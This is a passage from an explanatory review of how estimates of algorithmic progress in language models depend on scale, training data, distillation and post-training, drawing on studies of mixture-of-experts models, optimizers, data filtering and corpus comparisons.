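The highest estimates in the table come from comparisons of published systems that differ in several ways. For the Transformer, Sanderson and colleagues used operation counts from the original 2017 paper on translation. The upper end of their range comes from comparing one Transformer with an ensemble, which takes more compute to train because it combines the outputs of several separately trained models. The 11-fold figure for mixture of experts is the ratio of chip-hours for Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, which differ in data, hardware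 and many other parts of the design. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the lower figure of 7 more reliable. The published results show no training gain from multi-query attention. Sanderson and colleagues classify it as compute-dependent partly because it saves memory when a model is in use, which matters more for larger models but is a different benefit from saving training compute.

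For the Transformer, the two sets of experiments agree reasonably well. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted formula gives a gain of about 90-fold over the LSTM at the compute of the smaller 2017 translation model, roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues' gain is lower, at 20- to 50-fold, but they compared the Transformer with newer designs than a plain LSTM. Ho and colleagues' 7.2-fold is much lower, but their equation barely allows the gain to grow with scale.

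The gains from smaller innovations are also uncertain. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.44-fold gain, Sanderson and colleagues measured 1.87-fold and 1.35-fold gains at their two model sizes, and an earlier study by other researchers found a gain of 1.1- to 1.3-fold. Differences in the length of the training passages may explain part of the spread, since Gundlach and colleagues expect length to affect the result. The two groups also disagree about whether separate gains multiply. Sanderson and colleagues found that the combined gain from layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention was about 5% below the product of the separate gains, a much smaller shortfall than Gundlach and colleagues found. Sanderson and colleagues added improvements to an old baseline, whereas Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a modern one, and the same component can produce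 a different gain in each.

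## Other innovations whose benefit changes with scale

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is the best-documented gain that grows with compute, but one case can't show whether such gains are common. Researchers have tested several other innovations at more than one scale. As scale increases, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary Transformers appears to grow, the advantage of newer optimizers may shrink, and filtering web text can eventually do harm. The results often depend on what the researchers held equal in the comparison and how well they tuned the older method.

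### Mixture-of-experts models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes that mixture-of-experts models give a constant 2-fold gain. Two studies that trained these models at many sizes found larger gains over dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained more than 100 models whose experts together held 64 times as many parameters as an ordinary feed-forward layer. They varied the size of the experts through a setting called granularity, $G$. At a granularity of 8, each expert is an eighth of the usual size and each token goes to eight of them, so the computation per token hardly changes. The loss fits

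$$L = E + \left(A + \frac{g}{G^{\kappa}}\right)\frac{1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ counts all the parameters, active or not. Smaller experts lower the loss, but they give the router more options to score, and eventually that costs more than it saves. The best granularity rises with the compute budget. With the best choice at each budget, the researchers estimate that a model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the estimated gain exceeds 40-fold.

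The 20-fold figure applies at a compute budget close to the range of the experiments. The largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, of which roughly 86 million were active, and the longest runs used 130 billion tokens, so no run used more than about $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The 40-fold figure extrapolates the fit by more than five orders of magnitude in compute. The gain may also grow more slowly than the rise from 20-fold to 40-fold. The fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give almost the same compute exponent for mixture-of-experts models (0.065) and dense ones (0.063). With the published coefficients, which are rounded, the gain rises from about 19-fold at $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP to only about 28-fold at $5 \times 10^{25}$.

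Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, mostly with $10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. They first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data for each budget. They then varied the activation ratio $A$, the fraction of experts that process each token, from 100% down to 0.8%. At every budget the loss fell as the ratio fell. Their fitted formula for the gain is

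$$\text{CEG} = \hat{A}^{\,1.23 \,-\, 0.0761\log_{10} C \,+\, 0.0167(\log_2 G)^2 \,-\, 0.117\log_2 G}, \qquad \hat{A} \approx A + 0.016$$

The logarithm bases shown here are the ones that reproduce the paper's predictions. More compute makes the exponent more negative, which increases the gain because $\hat{A}$ is well below 1 for a sparse model. With 3.1% of the experts active and a granularity of 12, the gain is about 4.6-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 7.2-fold at $10^{22}$. Each tenfold increase in compute raises it by about 26%. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows much faster and slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase.

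To check the 7-fold prediction, the researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute. Their final training losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the mixture-of-experts model scored slightly higher on average across a set of benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0). This is good evidence for a roughly 7-fold gain at that scale, but a single pair of models cannot confirm how fast the gain grows.

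### Why the mixture-of-experts estimates differ

Tian and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their estimate and the 20-fold one to differences in setup. Krajewski's group activated a smaller share of the experts, 1 in 64 instead of 1 in 32, which increases the gain. They also used the same training settings throughout, whereas Tian's group adjusted them for each budget.

The amount of training text can reverse the trend. In 2022 Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind trained every model on 130 billion tokens and predicted that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models at very large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues argue that this is too little text for a very large model of either kind, and that the shortage hurts mixture-of-experts models more because they need longer training to be competitive. When the amount of text grows with the model, the predicted crossover disappears.

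Memory also affects the comparison. In the test by Tian's group, the mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters in total, nearly three times as many as the dense model, so it needed much more memory. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) instead gave both designs the same total number of parameters and the same training compute. Among models with about 2 billion parameters, the best one used 20% of its parameters on each token. Its error was lower than a dense model's with equal compute, but slightly higher than a dense model's with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute gain of about 1.4-fold.

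That model also needed 4.6 times as much training text as the dense model with equal compute, because each token took less compute. The researchers found that repeating text could replace most of the extra data with a small loss in performance. With total parameters fixed, the most efficient share of active parameters was about 20% at 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and models that activated less than about 15% did worse than dense ones. The benefit of ever-sparser models in the other studies therefore depends on being able to add parameters.

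| Study | Resources held equal | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over dense models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Loss, with total parameters free to grow | Up to about $7 \times 10^{19}$ | 20× at $10^{20}$ |
| Tian and colleagues | Loss, with total parameters free to grow | $10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$, plus one larger pair | 7× at $10^{22}$ |
| Li and colleagues | Training compute and total parameters | $9 \times 10^{20}$ for the 2-billion-parameter models | About 1.4× |

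A 2-fold gain is probably too low for a current mixture-of-experts model if memory is plentiful. It could be reasonable for 2023, because the larger estimates are for designs with many small experts, which researchers began to study systematically only in early 2024. It is also unclear whether using mixture-of-experts makes the scaling curve steeper. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and does not change the exponents.

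### Optimizers

AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, sets how far each parameter moves based on that parameter's own recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, rescaling the update so that no single direction dominates. Several groups have reported that Muon or similar methods cut training compute by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of these comparisons used badly tuned versions of AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. For the three smaller sizes, they tuned each optimizer's settings separately. They calculated how many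 tokens AdamW would need to match each result.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as efficient as the tuned AdamW. The best methods all treated parameters as matrices, and their advantage fell from about 1.4-fold at 130 million parameters to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to the results predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of text. For a given model size, however, the advantage grew with the amount of text. The gain from extra compute therefore depends on how a developer divides it between a larger model and more text.

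The decline with model size is also less certain than the tuning result. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, the researchers predicted most of the settings from smaller models. They ran a full search to check the predicted settings for AdamW but not for Muon, so poor settings could account for part of Muon's decline.

Newer results do not settle the question. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute, and raises the question of whether Muon changes the scaling exponent or only the constant. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measures a 1.55-fold saving (interval 1.49 to 1.63), but only at one target loss. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), developers used Muon to train the large Chinese models Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Those developers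 evidently thought it helped far above 7 billion parameters, but its adoption doesn't show how much compute it saved.

*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested Muon on diffusion transformers, which produce images by gradually removing noise. Here too, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of training steps at all four model sizes, from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

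Tuning can change both the size of a gain and whether it grows or shrinks with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared ordinary Muon with a version that changes how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero. When both used the same settings, the new version reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned both versions, the factor was only 1.03. As active parameters increased eightfold, the new version's advantage in loss shrank by about a third without tuning but grew by about 40% with it. This is a small study of one modification by a single researcher.

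*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the gap between SGD and Adam stayed about the same across the scales it tested.

### Filtering web text

Developers usually remove most web text before training because they think low-quality pages waste compute. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that the benefit of filtering can shrink until filtering does harm. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes for as long as further training helped or their compute allowed.

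With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it overtook all five filtered versions after enough training. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it seemed unlikely ever to overtake most of them.

Filtering leaves less text to learn from. A large model that trains for a long time has to repeat a small filtered set many times and learns less from each pass, while the unfiltered sample still contains unfamiliar text. Large models also seem better at handling poor text without losing what they learn elsewhere. When the researchers added documents with the words in random order, the smallest model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually improved in most cases. A model can still learn from the shuffled documents which words tend to appear together.

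Filtering's benefit changes with scale in a different way from the Transformer's. Filtering raises the lowest loss that training on a fixed set of text can reach. Near that limit, filtering's compute-equivalent gain falls below 1 and then towards zero.

The researchers repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and one common filter, and found that larger samples needed much more compute before unfiltered text outperformed filtered text. For the whole web, a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they project a crossover near $10^{30}$ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. At the token-to-parameter ratio in one of their two projections, this would mean training a model of about 17 trillion parameters on the pool about 40 times. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while compute is the main constraint. Forethought uses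 the result as an example of an improvement that may provide little gain at the frontier, but the projected crossover is well beyond present models.

### Image and speech models

In image classification, which architecture worked better also depended on the amount of training data. Convolutional networks, the standard design after AlexNet, apply the same small filters across an image, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them like tokens. It has to learn most of the spatial structure from examples. When trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. When trained on about 300 million images, it outperformed them and needed only about a quarter to half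 the compute to reach the same accuracy.

The early comparison, which suggested that Transformers gain an advantage in vision only at scale, as they do in language, used convolutional networks of an older design. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a newer family of convolutional networks on about 4 billion images, with compute budgets similar to those of large Vision Transformers. After further training on ImageNet, the best of them reached 90.4% accuracy on that dataset, about the same as Vision Transformers with comparable budgets. The early result still shows that Vision Transformers need more data to do well, but no longer that their advantage keeps growing.

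Evidence from speech agrees with the language experiments. In 2021, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol fitted scaling laws to models that learn to predict sound recordings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites their finding that the loss fell more steeply for Transformers than for LSTMs. This makes it less likely that the difference in slope comes from one tokenizer or one collection of web text. But the speech result concerns the same change of architecture, so it is weak evidence about other innovations.

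### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model tries many tasks and training makes its successful answers more likely. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so researchers need a different curve from the usual scaling law. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025):

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

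$R$ is the success rate, $R_0$ is its value before this training and $R_{\max}$ is its ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total improvement, and $b$ sets the steepness of the curve. Two methods can differ in speed, ceiling or both. A method that starts more slowly but has a higher ceiling looks worse in a short test, even though it does better in a long training run.

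Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods in this way. Some choices, such as the formula for the training objective and the numerical precision of the model's last layer, changed the ceiling. Others, such as how to average the objective over answers and which tasks to present when, mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. They successfully predicted the rest of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from its early part, which supports the curve for that method. The ceiling is still an extrapolation for methods they ran only briefly.

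These experiments compare ways of doing reinforcement learning, but they don't measure how the benefit of reinforcement learning itself depends on the size of the original model. Forethought thinks the benefit probably grows with model size, because a weak model rarely succeeds and so produces few correct answers to reinforce. It acknowledges that nobody has measured a clear relation between compute and the resulting gain, and that an experiment would be hard to design because so many earlier training stages affect the result.

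### Whether the data sets the slope

Other research suggests that the scaling exponent depends mainly on the data. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls with more training examples in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponent varied between tasks, but better models lowered the curve without making it steeper. In 2022 Yamini Bansal and colleagues found that in translation, replacing part of a Transformer with an LSTM, filtering the data or adding noise to it hardly changed the exponent. Training on machine-translated text instead of human translations made the curve flatter. Theoretical work also often treats the structure of the data as the main influence on the exponent.

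These findings conflict less with the Transformer result than they seem to. Both studies measured the exponent for data, $\beta$, but a compute-equivalent gain depends on the exponent for compute, $\gamma = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which also depends on the exponent for parameters, $\alpha$. Suppose two designs both have a $\beta$ of 0.3, but $\alpha$ is 0.2 for the old one and 0.3 for the new one. Then $\gamma$ rises from 0.12 to 0.15, and the new design's gain grows as $C^{0.25}$, so ten million times more compute would multiply the gain by about 56. The translation study also kept part of the Transformer in its LSTM variant, which may have preserved the Transformer's slope.

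The best-supported way to change the slope of the scaling curve is to change how a model carries information across a sequence, as the move from LSTMs to attention did. However, the evidence for this comes from small models. The case for mixture-of-experts models is weaker. Studies consistently find that their gain grows with scale when memory is not a constraint, but their estimates of how fast it grows differ. Updating several components of the Transformer together barely changed the slope.

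Most of these studies cover only two or three powers of ten in compute, which makes small differences in slope hard to detect. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, the mixture-of-experts gain grows by a factor of only about 1.6 when compute rises a hundredfold. Poor tuning alone changed the measured gain by a factor of 1.5 in Xin's optimizer test and by up to 2 in the test by Wen's group. A study that tunes one method less well at large sizes than at small ones could therefore find a false trend of that size or miss a real one.

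## How much of the gain comes from better data

Most of the experiments comparing old and new designs trained every model on the same text, so they measured model design alone. Developers of published systems changed their training text along with their methods, so estimates of algorithmic progress based on those systems include the effects of both. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the term "a bit of a misnomer" for this reason and uses "software progress" instead.

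Researchers can try to limit the problem by comparing successive models from the same family, in the hope that their training data are similar. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes using such comparisons to choose which innovations to test. But the data can change a great deal even within a family. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so most of Llama 3's training text was probably not in Llama 2's.

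### Why loss cannot compare training sets

A model's loss depends partly on how predictable the text is. Suppose the irreducible loss, the lowest that any model could reach, is 1.6 on a corpus of repetitive web pages and 2.0 on a more varied corpus. A model trained and tested on the repetitive pages reaches a loss of 2.1, and a model trained and tested on the varied text reaches 2.3. The first model has the lower loss, but it is 0.5 above the minimum for its text, while the second is 0.3 above.

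Testing both models on the same text removes this difference but favours the model whose training data most resemble the test. For example, adding Wikipedia text to a model's training data can lower its perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Researchers who compare corpora therefore usually score the models on tasks, such as multiple-choice questions. Task scores are noisier than loss and still favour training text that resembles the test, but they better measure what developers want from a model.

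The choice of measure also determines how much of the gain from better data an estimate can include. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold total comes from perplexity on old text collections. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data improve such a measure only slightly. Rates based on benchmark scores, such as Scher's, can include much more of the benefit, so the two kinds of estimate would need different corrections for data.

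### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but is far more capable. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to a larger training set that more closely targets the skills people test. In his account, developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it synthetic (written by AI models). They also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

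Millidge presents this as a judgement from experience and gives no detailed measurements. Training on a larger dataset also takes more compute, so the comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 does not isolate the effect of data quality. Ho notes that Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars. Developers clearly value such data, but their spending does not measure how much compute it saves.

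Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He is less sure that data can explain all of it. Some studies still find fast progress when they try to leave out models that learned from larger ones.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a published system's gain came from better data, because they cannot see the training data. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, matched two 2023 model families on a test of common sense with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter offered this as an example of an efficiency gain that did not depend on synthetic or specially purchased data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training set contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either better methods or better data could explain the result.

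As a more direct test, Millidge suggested training models with an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, using the same compute. Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026.

### Crossing seven recipes with seven corpora

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, an open model recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Newer recipes have better optimizers, position encodings, activation functions and normalization. The oldest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger web crawl and uses a classifier to select text that should improve model performance.

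They trained models with five compute budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and picked the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from its own training corpus. Loss is a fair way to compare these sizes because they all learn from the same corpus. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens.

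To calculate a gain, Patel and Han plotted score against compute. They took the score that the 2019 reference reached with a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or corpus first reached it. The gain is the ratio of the two budgets. With a reference budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, the results were:

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain | Gain per year | Compute needed to match the reference (FLOP) |
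|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45 to 1.57) | $8.3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19 to 1.29) | $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Both | About 15× | 1.57× (1.49 to 1.65) | $6.7 \times 10^{17}$ |

The ranges cover one standard deviation, and the 15-fold total comes from compounding the joint yearly rate over six years. Patel and Han summarize the result as 3.24 times as much gain from data as from models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add, data account for about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains.

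Patel and Han also conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores. The remaining 12% includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated using these runs because they trained each combination only once.

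That result is about scores at a single compute budget, and it doesn't mean that the compute savings multiply. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold, three times the joint gain. One possible reason is that the newest combination needs much less compute to match the reference, and newer recipes may help less at that smaller scale.

### What the small experiments leave out

The largest budget in these experiments was about 30,000 times smaller than GPT-3's, and the benefit of newer corpora could grow or shrink at larger scales. Small models gain a lot from clean text, and filtering can help less as compute grows. But newer corpora are also much larger, an advantage that hardly matters in these experiments. At 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{19}$ FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has enough text for that. Training on GPT-3's 300 billion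 tokens would mean repeating OpenWebText more than 30 times.

The experiments also exclude the largest gains in model design. They do not measure the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because GPT-2 is already a Transformer. They also do not measure the correction of the split between parameters and tokens, because Patel and Han looked for the best split for every recipe. Those two changes make up nearly 90% of Gundlach and colleagues' total on a logarithmic scale. Any gain from mixture-of-experts models is excluded too, because OLMo-2 is not one. Patel and Han think the main contribution of model design may have been to make larger amounts of compute usable.

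The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking of corpora. The Pile, which includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and they expect a coding benchmark to reward different data. At the largest budget, the GPT-NeoX recipe also scored below GPT-2's, although it had a lower loss on held-out text.

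They tuned little besides the learning rate. They searched for the best rate at five combinations of model size and amount of text, then fitted a formula to set it for other combinations. For OLMo-2, they used its developers' published settings instead. Because the tuning was limited, they expect the uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than the stated ranges. They did not test synthetic data or text written by paid experts, and most of their corpora are selections from the same web archive.

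### Many corpora with one recipe

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used up to a thousand times as much compute to compare corpora. Its benchmark fixes the model and the training code, and participants choose the text, either from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web pages or from other sources. The standard budgets run from $2 \times 10^{19}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The main measure, CORE, combines 22 tasks on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a perfect score.

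Models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four established corpora, had CORE scores between 34.2 and 36.9. The researchers built a new corpus, DCLM-Baseline, by keeping the tenth of documents that a simple classifier rated highest. The classifier's examples of good text came from popular explanations on Reddit and from a collection of instructions and answers, most of them written by AI models. When the researchers used Wikipedia pages as the examples instead, the CORE score fell from 41.0 to 35.7.

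They also trained 7-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered corpus from 2024, and compared them with models trained on DCLM-Baseline:

| Corpus | Training tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 |

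DCLM-Baseline did better than FineWeb-Edu with half as many tokens, so its gain on these tests is more than twofold. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain its scores. When the researchers removed passages that matched MMLU questions, the score rose from 51.8 to 52.7.

The paper's best-known figures are larger but come from less controlled comparisons. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline beat Llama 2 on MMLU with a seventh of the compute, and another came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less. Meta's models differed in training recipe as well as data. The second DCLM model was also trained on mathematics and code, and it still scored slightly lower than Llama 3 8B on MMLU (63.7 against 66.2). Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on far more text than is efficient for reaching a given score, which adds to the apparent saving.

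Corpora that did well at small scale usually did well at larger scale. Across ten ways of preparing the data, the scores of 7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 400-million-parameter models and 0.98 with those of 3-billion-parameter models. Small experiments are therefore useful for choosing a corpus. But the correlation would be the same if every difference between corpora shrank by half at larger scale, so it does not show that the compute saving stays constant as models grow.

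The gains from different improvements to a corpus can also overlap. Adding Wikipedia, books and other selected sources raised the CORE score of models trained on C4, an older web corpus, by 2.2 points, but lowered it by 1.2 points for models trained on DCLM-Baseline.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Better data appears to save more compute than it does, because some of that data comes from other models, which also use compute. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, which is usually larger. The teacher assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, and the student learns to match those probabilities, which give it more information than the one token that came next. With synthetic data, the teacher writes text for the student to learn from. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used by the teacher.

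*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, a smaller version of BERT, the language model Google released in 2018. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters instead of 110 million, and it kept 97% of BERT's average score on a set of language tasks (77.0 against 79.5). Training took about 90 hours on eight Nvidia V100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that DistilBERT used 3% of BERT's training compute, which looks like a 33-fold gain.

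DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, however. It learned from BERT's predictions and started with parameters copied from every other BERT layer. When Sanh and colleagues started from random parameters instead, the average score fell by 3.7 points, more than the gap between the two models.

If training BERT takes 100 units of compute and training DistilBERT takes 3, the two together take 103. Counting the teacher, somebody who wants only one small model gains nothing from distillation. If $k$ students share the same teacher, the gain for each student is

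$$\text{gain} = \frac{100}{100/k + 3}$$

When the teacher's training compute is included, the gain is 0.97 times for one student, 7.7 for ten and 25 for a hundred. A developer that already has a teacher can reasonably leave that compute out, but doing so when measuring progress across the whole field counts earlier compute as an algorithmic gain. Ho makes a related point about effective compute, arguing that distillation from existing models reduces the compute needed to match their abilities but does not let a developer surpass them with the same compute budget.

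Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested the full cost with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. With the usual approximation for operations per token, their compute total is

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the parameters of the student and the teacher, $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student learns from, and $D_T$ is the number the teacher learned from. The three terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text and training the teacher. (The researchers used a more exact count because the approximation is poor for small models.)

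Suppose a 7-billion-parameter teacher was trained on 140 billion tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter student is trained on 20 billion. Training the student takes $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, running the teacher takes $2.8 \times 10^{20}$, and training the teacher takes $5.9 \times 10^{21}$. The total is about 52 times the compute used to train the student.

When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train the teacher, ordinary training always produced a better model than distillation for the same model size and total compute. When the teacher already existed or had other uses, distillation was more efficient up to a compute budget that rose with the student's size. A stronger teacher did not always help, and one too strong for its student made the student worse. These experiments measured loss on ordinary web text, so they do not show whether synthetic text for mathematics or coding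 would justify the compute needed for a teacher.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats distillation, or learning from richer laboratories' models, as a separate source of efficiency, alongside inventing new methods and copying existing ones. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that distillation should improve small models only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that a better teacher lets a developer make a smaller student with the same performance, so the gains can continue. If teachers improve because developers spend more compute on them each year, a study that counts only the students' compute will record some of the growth in teachers' compute as algorithmic progress.

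### GPT-2's performance at 1/600 of the cost

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models, combines gains from data, methods and hardware. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) reports that a model trained with nanochat beat GPT-2's CORE score after about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for 73 dollars. He estimates that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about 43,000 dollars, for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 60% a year.

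Byrnes suggests how the 600 might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | Epoch AI's trend of 30% more computation per dollar each year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Guess |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | 2.5× | Guess |
| Better data | 8× | Guess |
| Total | 600× | Karpathy's cost figures |

Byrnes offers the breakdown as a quick plausibility check and says he has no experience training language models. His guess for data reflects the difference between GPT-2's training data, which came from web pages linked on Reddit, and FineWeb-Edu, which nanochat used. The factors have to multiply to 600, so if one guess is too high, at least one of the others must be too low. Even the hardware factor comes from a general trend rather than a comparison of the two chips.

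Optimizations such as faster code and lower numerical precision reduce cost, but like FlashAttention, they usually don't reduce the number of operations. Commenters on an earlier version of the essay thought Byrnes had overestimated their effect. One listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used 30% to 55% of their chips' peak speed, with no large improvement over time. Byrnes accepts that much of the optimization work only keeps utilization from falling as developers connect more chips.

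Operation counts give a rough check on the other two guesses. Eight H100s running for 3.04 hours can perform at most about $8.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2 took $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train. The H100 run therefore used at least 22 times less compute, or about 43 times less if the chips ran at half their peak speed. Byrnes's factors for learning algorithms and data multiply to 40, which is consistent with these figures.

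The check cannot show how much of that saving came from data. Patel and Han also found a larger gain from data (12.0) than from model design (3.7), but they used different corpora and benchmarks. A later change to nanochat gives a more direct measurement of one step. In March 2026 a contributor replaced its training data with ClimbMix, a corpus from Nvidia, and the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a 1.4-fold saving.

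## Post-training, reasoning and inference compute

The experiments on corpora and model designs mostly measure progress in pre-training, the main pass over text. Much of what recent models can do comes from later stages, in which developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers and let it write out long reasoning before it replies. Long reasoning takes more inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to produce its answers. A study that counts only training compute records the whole improvement as algorithmic progress, even if each answer now takes thirty times as much computation.

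Most estimates of algorithmic progress mainly cover pre-training because developers publish so little about the rest. Anson Ho writes in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that public data on post-training compute is too limited to establish a reliable trend. Studies such as Scher's, which are based on the scores of finished models, include some of the benefit of post-training, but outsiders rarely know how much compute it took.

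The main estimate Ho knows of for post-training is a threefold improvement per year, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing risks from its models. Anthropic calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it. Ho's own best guess for all training, including post-training, is about 10-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, though he says his answer might change from one day to the next.

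### Converting post-training techniques into training compute

Researchers can still estimate the value of a single post-training technique. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates, for a range of techniques, how many times more training compute a model without the technique would need to match the score of a model with it. The estimates use published results and predate the first reasoning models.

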